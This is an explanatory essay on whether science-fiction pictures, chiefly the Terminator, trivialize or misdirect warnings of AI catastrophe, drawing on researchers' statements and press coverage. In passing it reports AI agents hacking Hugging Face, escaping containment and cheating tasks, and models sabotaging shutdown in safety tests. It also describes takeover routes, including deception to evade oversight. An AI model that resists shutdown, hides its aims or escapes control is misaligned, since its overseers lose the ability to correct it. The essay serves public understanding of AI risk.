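# Do science-fiction pictures trivialize or convey warnings of AI catastrophe?

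## What do the pictures show, and what do the warnings say?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. News organisations often illustrate stories about it with science-fiction images, such as a scene from a *Terminator* film or a robot with a menacing face. Critics say these pictures make the warnings look like fantasy and lead readers to think of armed robots, when the feared danger is software. Defenders say a famous film is the quickest way for most people to grasp what the warnings are about.

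The physicist Stephen Hawking was the source of one such story in December 2014. The BBC had asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his answer that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". In Rappler's longer account, Hawking called the primitive AI of the day very useful but expected a full AI to "take off on its own" and redesign itself. The comparison with the *Terminator* films is in the reporter's paraphrase, and the quotations mention no robot, weapon or film.

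The South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking warns Terminator-style artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind* reported a remark about AI that rewrites itself, and its headline compared such AI to the Terminator. The paper illustrated the article with a still from *Terminator Salvation* that, according to the caption, showed Christian Bale as John Connor, who leads the human resistance.

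### What the warnings claim

The best-known warning is a single sentence. The *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories, listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading laboratories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion and to show how many experts shared the worry. It is too short to describe how AI might cause extinction, so it gives a picture editor nothing to photograph.

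Warnings from inside the companies grew blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still at the company, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, that Hinton had estimated 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk, whose company builds the chatbot Grok, had put the risk as high as 20%.

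How a catastrophe would happen is harder to pin down. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the Associated Press quoted Coxon's concession that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described some to the agency AFP, whose report appeared as Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026). Russell said an AI that finds humans in the way of its goals could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or could talk people into nuclear war and hack the systems that warn of incoming missiles. He stressed that the fear is not about current systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first need much better long-term planning and more skill at hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown, but the article does not list a humanoid body as a requirement.

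Three technical ideas lie behind these scenarios. The first is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, even without malice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, compares humanity in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* to ants on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam, whose builders want a dam and do not hate ants. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, retold for AFP by Boyle (2023) in *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.

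Instrumental convergence is the argument that agents with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims. Suppose one system's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to cure a disease. Neither can finish the job if somebody switches it off, and both will get further with more computers, money and energy. Each therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, although nobody gave it either aim. The argument concerns systems that plan capably towards a goal, and people dispute how far it fits the programs companies build. But it explains why Bengio, whom Boyle quotes, says machines with "a self-preservation goal" would mean trouble.

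A software agent is an AI program that takes actions through computers and networks and has no body. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) contrasts it with a chatbot, which only responds to what someone types, and claims that an agent could do anything a person could do on a computer. By July 2026, an OpenAI system operating outside human supervision had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. An embodied threat comes from machines with bodies, such as humanoid robots or armed drones. The two categories can overlap. In Russell's pathogen scenario, robots make and spread the germs but do not kill anyone directly.

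### Skynet and the Terminator

Most of the pictures in dispute go back to two films by James Cameron, *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the story, the American military hands control of its strategic defences to a computer system, Skynet. The system learns quickly, and when its alarmed operators try to shut it down, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. A few humans survive and fight back. Skynet then sends a humanoid killing machine, the Terminator, back in time to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the future leader of the resistance, and the resistance sends a soldier to protect her. In the second film, a more advanced machine tries to kill John, while a reprogrammed Terminator of the original type defends him. Sarah and John also try to prevent Skynet from being created.

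The Terminator story has two dangers, Skynet and Arnold Schwarzenegger's android, and the android gets far more screen time. Skynet is software, and its war happens mostly offscreen, so the audience hears about it from other characters. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias concedes that anyone who takes his comparison to be about the android will "understandably think I'm an idiot". He is referring to the nuclear war.

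Cameron draws the comparison in the same place. In GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, he says that combining AI with weapons systems, including nuclear ones, might lead to a "Terminator-style apocalypse". Fortune (2026) likewise compared the Hugging Face break-in to Skynet, not to the android. In speech, then, "Terminator" can refer to either Skynet or the android, but a photograph of the android cannot convey Skynet to a reader who does not already know the plot.

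### The pictures in print

News outlets have run the same warning with very different pictures. When the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, HotHardware's *AI Experts From Google, OpenAI And Elsewhere Issue Dire Extinction Warning* showed a robot finger and a human finger about to touch. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* used HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a science-fiction character with no humanoid body. Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* used a photograph of a laptop showing ChatGPT's welcome screen.

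Boyle's article for AFP allows a cleaner comparison of pictures, because several outlets printed the same text a few weeks later. Boyle called the red-eyed Terminator "a seductive image, particularly for the media", and added that experts had rubbished the idea. The Jakarta Post put the article under a photograph from a thirtieth-anniversary film screening, apparently of *The Terminator*. Prothom Alo, Inquirer and Briefly News all titled it *Will AI really destroy humanity?* but chose different pictures. Prothom Alo used a robot with a humanlike face from a London exhibition. Inquirer (2023) showed no robot, only an AI logo blended with four fake Twitter accounts. Briefly News' version is the oddest, because it used the caption under its lead picture to report that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, had explicitly dismissed the Terminator scenario.

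Pictures published with AI warnings still showed robots in the autumn of 2026, though some of the robots were now real. Geo News illustrated Russell's scenarios with a picture of visitors inspecting a robot on display in New Delhi, and ABC News showed a worker walking past Chinese robots at a trade fair in Beijing. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) carried a library picture of "AI and human reaching out to one another". These examples show how widely the choices vary, but not how often editors choose a robot, because they were not drawn as a sample.

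### Three questions

People who argue about these pictures tend to conflate three questions. One is whether the picture shows the danger that the story describes. Comparing the picture with the warning's claims is enough to answer this, without a survey. The two do not match in the Hawking story, and a picture of a robot at a trade fair does not show the hacked early-warning systems that Russell describes.

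Whether a picture leads readers to take the warning less seriously is a separate question, and answering it requires evidence from readers. The obvious test is to give comparable groups the same article with different pictures and ask each group how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. Anecdotes are weaker evidence. The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), an opinion column, opens with Skynet and argues that people who have seen how the film ends are unlikely to repeat its mistake. The columnist uses the film as a reason for disbelief, but the column does not show whether the film caused that disbelief or only supplied a good opening for it. The column also discusses the film's plot rather than a picture.

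A picture may also attract readers who would otherwise skip the article. Yglesias's case depends largely on this effect. He argues that most people will never read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but they do like talking about films. An experiment on belief can't measure this effect, because the researchers give everyone the article. They would have to count how many people open the story under each picture.

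A film picture can make a warning less convincing to those who read it and still leave more people convinced. In an invented example, 1,000 people scroll past a story with a plain picture, 50 open it, and 40% of those come away taking the warning seriously, which makes 20 people. With a picture of the Terminator instead, 100 open it but only 30% take it seriously, which makes 30. The result would reverse if the gain in clicks were small enough or the loss of belief large enough. The example also leaves out accuracy, since the ten extra people may be worried about the wrong danger, such as androids.

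### Four kinds of evidence

It also matters which kind of picture a piece of evidence is about. A film still shows a particular character from a particular story, and what it conveys depends on how much of that story the reader remembers. A stock image is a picture that a newsroom licenses from a library and that was not made for the article it illustrates. The generic robot in a stock image does not come from a story, as Skynet does. News photographs of real robots are similar to stock images because the article is usually not about the robot shown, although they do show something that exists.

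Unlike a picture on its own, a speaker who compares AI to a film can explain which part of the film they mean. Coxon said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* (2026). Yglesias recommends the comparison only if whoever uses it makes clear that the worry is about the offstage part. His defence does not cover a still of Schwarzenegger with no explanation attached. Words can also mislead without a picture. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Quits Job Over Fears* (2026) reported Coxon's warning about AI systems with the words "Robots Will Wipe Out The Human Race" in the headline.

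The fourth kind is watching a whole film. *The Terminator* takes about two hours and gives viewers characters, suspense and a reason for what Skynet does, which a glance at a thumbnail does not. People also choose which films to watch, so those who have seen it may have differed from everyone else before they saw it.

In practice, articles mix these kinds. The South China Morning Post combined a still with a comparison in the headline. Inquirer's *Report Highlights the Risks of AI Dominance, 'Terminator' Scenario*, an article on AI agents that deceive people and gain power, combined the film's name with a stock picture. If readers of either story dismissed the warning, the cause might be the picture, the headline, their memories of the film, or the warning itself.

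## What do AI researchers dislike about these pictures?

Researchers who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone have complained about the same picture, the Terminator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on how to build advanced AI that doesn't destroy the world, told the neuroscientist Sam Harris in a 2018 podcast that "all of us on all sides of this issue are annoyed" with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the transcript as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*. "Every" was an exaggeration, but researchers on different sides do object. Some think the pictures spread a false fear, while others think the fear is justified and the pictures make it look silly. People with either belief, or with no stated view on catastrophe, also object when a newsroom puts the Terminator on a story about a modest technical result.

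### A false fear

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research laboratory, discussed these pictures in a 2017 interview with The Verge. *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, an article on the entertainment site The A.V. Club, quoted his recollection that the picture with an AI article used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent". He was glad to see less of it because researchers were very far from building anything like a Terminator, and in general intelligence "we're not even close to a rat". He allowed that AI carried real dangers, but saw none "in the immediate or even medium term". The A.V. Club responded in jest, comparing LeCun to the misguided film character who insists that the monsters are harmless and refusing to give up the pictures.

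Two years later, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) made the different argument that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. If it is right, this argument would hold for a machine of any ability, whereas the claim that dangerous machines are far off gets weaker as the technology improves. Yudkowsky had already given the usual reply in the 2018 podcast, with a line he credits to Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." LeCun's argument rules out machines that inherit an animal's drives, but not instrumental convergence, which requires no instinct.

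Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, was the most dismissive of the fear of an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI. "The reality is, that's not going to happen," he said in BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs*, which featured four researchers and appeared in 2019, the week the film opened. He explained that people who talk about such risks usually have in mind artificial general intelligence, a machine with the mental abilities to act beyond its makers' control. He thought this unrealistic because progress still came in "very specific skills within controlled domains".

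The BBC's reporter compared the films to *Jaws*, which changed many people's opinion of sharks in ways that didn't match the science. *Jaws* misled people because real sharks are much less dangerous than the one in the film, and the complaint assumes the same is true of AI. If real AI might be as dangerous as Skynet, or worse, the Terminator films could get nearly every detail wrong and still leave the audience with roughly the right amount of fear.

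Grefenstette's description of the field was reasonable in 2019, when AI could, as the article put it, just about play board games and recognise faces. It doesn't fit 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can now dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe on the ground that AI systems only have narrow skills in controlled settings, though the break-in doesn't prove that one will happen.

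Writers outside the laboratories still make this kind of complaint. Reason magazine's *The Terminator: The Original Killer AI*, a review of the first film, says that murderous metal machines make people "more freaked out about artificial intelligence than they should be". On 18 September 2026 the columnist Steven Greenhut responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with an R Street Institute op-ed, *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. Greenhut told readers to calm down because Terminators aren't coming, but he was using the picture himself rather than objecting to it. Complaints about the pictures from AI researchers themselves are hard to find in 2025 and 2026.

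### A true warning that looks silly

In the podcast, Harris brought up the films. He wanted to "close the door" on what he called a cartoon fear, in which AIs turn spontaneously malicious and armies of robots attack. He described it as a straw man set up by critics. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that nobody on his side of the argument thinks processors will defy the laws of physics and acquire a wish to hurt people.

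Yudkowsky himself worried that a safe version of a very powerful AI might take two years longer to build than a "sloppy" version whose inner workings nobody understands. If so, careful developers would finish too late. To show how things could go wrong without malice, he imagined asking such an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells, a task hard enough to require new biotechnology. An AI that maximized its chance of success might prevent its own shutdown or build giant fortresses around the strawberries. A picture of a red-eyed android with a gun adds hostility that is absent from his example.

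His complaint here is that the picture misstates his claim, not that it makes the claim look ridiculous. He comes closer to the second point elsewhere in the conversation, when he imagines how researchers who struggle to make a program draw a bird would react to being told that an AI might deceive people. They ask who would bother to teach it to, and answer, "This is a Hollywood plot." They have a technical reason for doubt, and comparing the warning to a film is a quick way to express it.

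On the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, whether the danger was real. Piper replied that crazy science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk, because people picture robots that loathe humanity and a lone time traveller, and conclude that the whole subject is ridiculous. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the exchange in a 2022 essay. Piper was answering a film clip and a spoken comparison, so the remark is about the films' reputation and applies only indirectly to stills in newspapers.

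The same essay reports a consensus among the leading communicators of AI risk that Terminator comparisons do harm. It bases this on a handful of examples, including Piper and Yudkowsky, rather than a count. skluug thinks these communicators are mistaken, partly because Skynet acts out of self-defence rather than hatred in the first two films. Harris and Piper's descriptions therefore match what many people remember of the Terminator better than they match the plot.

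In December 2023, according to Reason, Sam Altman complained that when OpenAI started, "every article about us used the same Terminator photo", but he also conceded that the greatest science-fiction stories he knew were about AIs going rogue. He probably said this in Atlanta on 11 December, at an event that *Sam Altman says he doesn't mind being humanity's lightning rod* (Pringle, 2023) described as his first in-person appearance since OpenAI fired and rehired him. *Sam Altman Defends AI Thrust Days After Retaking OpenAI's Helm* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reported from the same event that fictional rogue AIs like the Terminator had always fascinated him.

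Altman can't have thought the fear baseless, since he had signed the statement on extinction risk seven months earlier. In Atlanta he went on to say that people need little imagination to see how AI could go wrong "because we grew up with that in the media". AIPressRoom's *Sam Altman Says He's Fascinated With the Terminator* quotes him as adding, "That's why we work so hard on safety." In September 2026 he told the interviewer in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". So his beliefs put him nearer to Yudkowsky than to Grefenstette. But he gave no reason for his complaint about the photo, and a chief executive may dislike seeing a killing machine beside his company's name whatever he thinks about extinction.

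### The wrong picture for the story

Some complaints have little to do with catastrophe. BBC News noted that outlets had repeatedly used stills from the Terminator films in stories about "relatively incremental breakthroughs". LeCun had made a similar point in 2017 about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He said teaching a machine to play Go was "completely separate" from building "intelligent robots running round the streets". A picture of the Terminator on a story about Go is misleading even if every warning of extinction is correct, so Yudkowsky could accept this complaint as easily as LeCun.

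Neil Lawrence, who had just left Amazon for a professorship at Cambridge, told the BBC that when he sees such a picture he assumes the article is clickbait. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, told the BBC that she skips over the picture as she would an advert. Two experts' habits are little evidence of how ordinary readers react, but they do show that a film still can put some readers off a story as well as attract others. An expert who has learned to skip pictures of the Terminator on stories about board games may also skip one on a serious warning.

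Their reasons differ from LeCun's. Lawrence thought "computers and statistics" was a better name for much of what people call AI, since most of it uses large amounts of computing power and data to find correlations. Bryson objected that the press treats AI as though somebody had dug it up or found it on Mars, when it is "just a technology that people use to do things". She wanted journalists to show the cubicles of the people who develop it. But she also said AI was already helping to destroy democracies and corrupt economies. Neither told the BBC whether AI might one day end humanity, so grouping them with Grefenstette would be a stretch. Both saw some use in the film. Lawrence said it might make people think about future wars, and Bryson thought it good for people to consider the problems of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

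Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, gave the fullest account of this kind of harm in April 2022. He leads AI education at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, which published his remarks as *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*. When he first taught an introductory course, more than a decade earlier, many students had got their ideas of AI from Isaac Asimov and other novelists. He thinks one was disappointed that the course was largely mathematics. He said that every time he sees a picture of a terminator, he has to show people countless other images to make them forget it. He warns journalists not to use one if they want to interview him again.

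Roos argued that clichéd pictures stop people from noticing the AI already used in public administration, politics and their free time, and drive away people who are needed in the debate. He gave the example of his wife, a doctor, who changes the channel as soon as science fiction comes on. He was most worried about politicians, because a lawmaker who thinks of AI as futuristic will ask what to do if it ever arrives. Roos called this "a terrible way of embarking on drawing up legislation", since AI had been changing society for at least ten years.

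All of this is anecdote, and Roos offered no figures on what lawmakers believe or where their beliefs come from. He compared AI to a hammer or a pocketknife, which is closer to LeCun's view than to Yudkowsky's, since a hammer doesn't resist being put down. But people who expect a catastrophe could also use his argument about lawmakers, because if a robot from the future makes AI seem a long way off, it may make the danger seem distant too.

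### How Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio said in a 2019 BBC article that he disliked the Terminator films for several reasons. Their picture of AI was "really not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built", either then or in the foreseeable future. "We are very far from super-intelligent AI systems," he added, and there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. The best systems of the day couldn't even control the body of a mouse. He thought people should worry more about how humans abuse the power that AI gives them.

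This put his view of catastrophe close to LeCun's and Grefenstette's, though he was more careful than Grefenstette. He said "very far" and "may", and he didn't say it would never happen.

ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to the chatbot, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass humans. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he said that progress had gone much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and that what he was playing with "would have sounded like science fiction a few years before". In 2019 he had disliked science-fiction films partly because their AI was so far from real systems, but by 2025 he was comparing real systems to science fiction to show how far they had come.

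Bengio seems to have changed his view reluctantly. In June 2023, a few weeks after signing the statement on extinction risk, he went through the arguments in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* and said he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". That August, he wrote *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, partly to explain why rational colleagues disagree so strongly about the risk. In a passage reproduced in a linkpost on the site GreaterWrong, he calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring that research can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. He also thinks he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control to superhuman AIs.

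The August essay opens with Bengio's objection to a BBC headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he had never told anybody this. About a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentioned his many debates with his friend LeCun, whose views on some of these questions were "very different from mine". Both men had disliked the same film images, and for a while they gave much the same reason.

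By the autumn of 2026, Bengio was one of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told AFP that the central threat was software agents that could get through any company's defences. He said the outcome could, at the extreme, be "the destruction of humanity", but that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

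BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) illustrated that interview with an ordinary photograph of Bengio. But the page's title tag, the text that browsers show on a tab, was "Canadian pioneer Yoshua Bengio fears robot mutiny". The remarks AFP quoted were about programs, companies and persuasion, and none mentioned a robot. The photograph avoided the problem that Roos and Bryson complain about, but the title tag still introduced a robot.

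On 23 September, Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped containment, cheated on their tasks and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and it calls the dangers "real and imminent". He mentioned no films or robots, and instead used the picture of a car speeding blindly into dense fog, with his children and his grandson beside him. The people in the car are in danger because it is going too fast for anyone to see what lies ahead, and nothing in the picture is hostile. On 24 November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he again spoke of a race.

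Bengio does not appear to have spoken publicly about Terminator pictures since 2019. Futurism's *Final Destination* contrasted "Terminator"-esque scenarios with the subtler manipulation he had warned of, but the comparison was the outlet's own. In the same article, he described experiments suggesting that an AI forced to choose between its goals and a human life might let the human die.

Bengio's case still helps to separate dislike of the picture from disbelief in the risk. He has clearly abandoned only one of the reasons he gave in 2019, that superintelligence was very far away. He still worries about what people do with AI, since his Security Council speech lists misuse by terrorists and the concentration of power alongside loss of control. And an android doesn't look like a program breaking into a company's network, just as it didn't look like the face-recognition software of 2019. He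 could therefore object to the picture today and still believe fully in the danger. It is unknown whether he does object, so Yudkowsky remains the clearer example of someone who held both views at once. But Bengio's 2019 remarks about the films are not evidence that he doubts the warnings now.

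## Do killer-robot pictures show the wrong danger?

Someone can believe the warnings about AI and still think an armed robot is the wrong picture to illustrate them. The Future of Life Institute makes the fullest case for this view in its list of AI myths, which starts from the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". Articles like that typically come with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The Institute says these articles sum up exactly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about, and that they combine mistakes about consciousness, evil and robots.

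### Consciousness, evil and robots

Whether a machine has experiences is a real question in philosophy, but it doesn't affect the risk. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. A capable system with the wrong goals can also do harm without malice. Some doubters object that a machine can't have goals, and the Institute replies with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile has no feelings about its target, but the simplest way to explain its flight is that its goal is to hit something. It endangers the pilot it is chasing whether or not people call that a goal.

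The mistake about robots is the easiest to see in a photograph. The Institute says a misaligned superhuman AI needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". With that connection, it might get rich by outsmarting financial markets, out-invent human researchers, develop weapons that nobody else understands, or manipulate political leaders, who already have armies. Even if robots were physically impossible, a rich and clever AI could pay or trick large numbers of people into unknowingly working for it. People control tigers because they are smarter, and the Institute thinks a smarter machine could control people for the same reason.

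In September 2026 Axios named similar routes, including biological and chemical weapons and a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure. It also described a path to catastrophe in which the AI never rebels but people use it as a weapon, and a picture of a lone android leaves those people out.

Pictures convey some of these mistakes more clearly than others. They show a robot, and its red eyes and gun imply that it means harm. Consciousness is harder to show. A humanlike face may hint at a mind, but a reader who concludes that the machine has "woken up" probably got that idea from the headline or the text.

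The Institute says only that an internet connection is enough for an AI "to cause us trouble", and killing everyone would take more. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described how he and two colleagues studied what it would take, considering nuclear war, engineered germs and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A germ that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, so the AI would also have to reach the communities that shut themselves away. The team did not rule extinction out, but thought it would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident.

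In their view, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective and control dangerous physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and then keep running without people to support it. The last requirement suggests that bodies matter at least somewhat, because computers need electricity and repairs. An AI that killed its maintenance staff would presumably need machines to replace them, though those machines wouldn't have to look like the humanoid robots in films.

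Vermeer's team asked only about extinction, not about a permanent loss of control. An AI that already governed people would not need to replace them, and it would be under no time pressure in whatever it did next.

### Why Skynet attacks

The pictures deserve the criticism that they portray AI as evil more than the films do. skluug went back to the dialogue to find out why Skynet attacks, and neither character who explains it mentions hatred. In *The Terminator*, the soldier from the future says that the defence computers were "trusted to run it all", and that the system then saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". In *Terminator 2*, the reprogrammed android says that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and "Skynet fights back".

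skluug suspects that critics who remember a hateful Skynet are confusing it with the AI in *The Matrix*, which gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague. HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is another case of an AI that turns hostile as a means to an end. It attacks the crew because they talk about shutting it down, and it thinks this would endanger the mission.

The two *Terminator* speeches differ slightly, however, because nobody tries to switch Skynet off in the first. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring, takes that speech to mean that the system had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats and decided that everyone was a threat. The Next Web (2019) similarly says that Skynet's makers programmed it to safeguard the world, and that the robots are bent on destroying humanity "because we accidentally told them to". On these readings, Skynet is a case of misalignment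 first and self-preservation second, and neither involves malice.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, disagrees. Eden calls Skynet malevolent and says serious writers on AI risk worry about machines that are indifferent to people. The dialogue supports skluug on why the war starts. But Eden's evidence for malevolence is the killer robots that chase crowds and mercilessly gun them down, and these are closer to what an audience remembers than a few lines of explanation. "Indifferent" doesn't fit Skynet either, because it pays close attention to people and sets out to remove them as an obstacle, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine destroys them because they are made of useful material. Instrumental convergence covers both reasons for killing people.

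Some real models have behaved a little like Skynet when faced with shutdown. VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* credits James Cameron with getting self-preservation right, and cites experiments by Palisade Research and other safety groups in which advanced models sometimes sabotaged attempts to turn them off. Palisade calls this a "survival drive", meaning that the system puts its survival first so that it can complete its assigned goals. This behaviour would be unexpected if, as LeCun argues, machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved. The researchers staged the tests to look for it, so the results don't show how common it is.

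### The picture, the films and the warnings

A still of the android and the plot of the films differ from the warnings in different places.

| | A still of the android | The first two films | Warnings about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | An armed machine | Skynet, after the military hands over its defences | One AI system, or many that people have come to depend on |
| Motive | Apparent malice | Self-preservation, or an order to remove threats | Goals that the makers did not intend |
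| Consciousness | A face hints at it | Skynet becomes self-aware in the second film | Irrelevant |
| Speed | Not shown | 25 days from going online to war | Disputed, from very fast to many years |
| Bodies | The whole subject | Many robots, but Skynet itself is software | Unnecessary at the start, perhaps useful later |
| Can people fight back? | Perhaps, with enough guns | Yes, in a long war | Probably not, against a far more capable AI |
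| Time travel | Not shown | Drives the plot | Absent |

Time travel is the easiest difference to set aside. skluug points out that people who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity, not whether a cyborg will travel back in time to kill someone.

The way the films depict the fight is a more serious problem. skluug concedes that they show a broadly fair contest, in which the machines never do anything especially clever, such as inventing a technology far beyond human weapons. The films need people to stand a chance. skluug answers that the real risk would then be "worse than Terminator", which is hardly a reason to tell people that it is unlike the film.

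Several readers thought the essay was too lenient on the films and had skipped the most obvious problem, the robots. One wrote that *Terminator* carries the false assumption that the danger is concentrated in androids. Another accepted that Skynet's backstory contains the alignment problem, but said the films are almost entirely about people winning physical fights against robots, and that such fights would never happen if an AI suddenly became far more capable than its opponents. If so, most of each film undermines the brief warning in the backstory. A third reader worried that people confuse AI with robotics and so draw the wrong conclusion about how to respond.

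The essayist granted that the robots were a large omission but was not much troubled by it. Nobody would be comfortable letting things reach a war with robot armies, so imagining one doesn't make the danger seem small. Any single route to an AI takeover is unlikely, and a speaker who picks one invites an argument about whether it would work. Humanoid robots are an especially unlikely route, but people can picture them easily.

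This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the comparison trivializes the risk, but a much weaker one against the charge that it misdirects people. Someone who expects androids may think the important precaution is keeping guns away from robots. Someone who has learned from the films that a brave resistance can win after the machines attack may also see less need to act before an attack. If the critics are right about a much more capable opponent, only acting beforehand would work.

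### A catastrophe without a battle

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano wrote that AI catastrophe would probably not match the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano, who works on making AI systems try to do what people intend, described in two parts the failure he thought more likely.

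In the first part, AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure, which is not always what they want. A police force wants to prevent crime, but what it can measure is reported crime and how safe people say they feel. Powerful systems working towards those numbers would eventually improve them by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Advisers would manipulate investors into thinking that their money is changing the world. At first people would notice such problems and correct the measures, but the corrections would become too complicated for human reasoning, and AI would take over that job too. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer. Christiano calls this going out with a whimper. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* uses the same phrase from T. S. Eliot, and argues that fanciful fears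 about Skynet hide AI's subtler harms.

The second part ends with a bang. Training an AI system amounts to searching through an enormous number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. If the search finds a system that seeks influence for its own sake, that system will score well too, because doing the task well is a good way to gain influence. Testing for trustworthiness may not help, since such a system has every reason to look trustworthy. Christiano said he didn't know how often such systems would appear, but he thought it very plausible that they would by default.

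At first the influence-seekers would make themselves useful and seem harmless. Over time, society would come to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. The influence-seekers would then have less reason to behave, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. Christiano also allowed for a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order one day and "find it is ignored".

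Later that year, Dylan Matthews used these ideas in a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He took "influence" to mean influence over other people, the kind a startup needs with investors or a campaigner needs with members of Congress. In his version of the second part, the danger was therefore machines that are extremely good at persuasion and still give advice after society has broken down.

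skluug quotes Christiano's correction. He had meant influence in a wider sense that included "controls the military" as a central example, and he said the second part "really is more like Terminator". He thought the article had done better with the first part. skluug adds that the article also got the film wrong, by saying that people built Skynet in order to slaughter other people. In a comment under the essay, somebody who is evidently the article's author thanks skluug for the feedback and admits to not having seen *Terminator* in a while.

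But Christiano didn't want the robot army at the centre of the story. In the discussion that produced the correction, he agreed that robot armies were important to the second part, but said there were easier ways for humanity to fail than by losing a clean war. The decisions that matter are made long before robots are killing everyone. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the same problem as one of delegation. Once people have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have created a collective system much more powerful than themselves, which could stop them from taking the work back.

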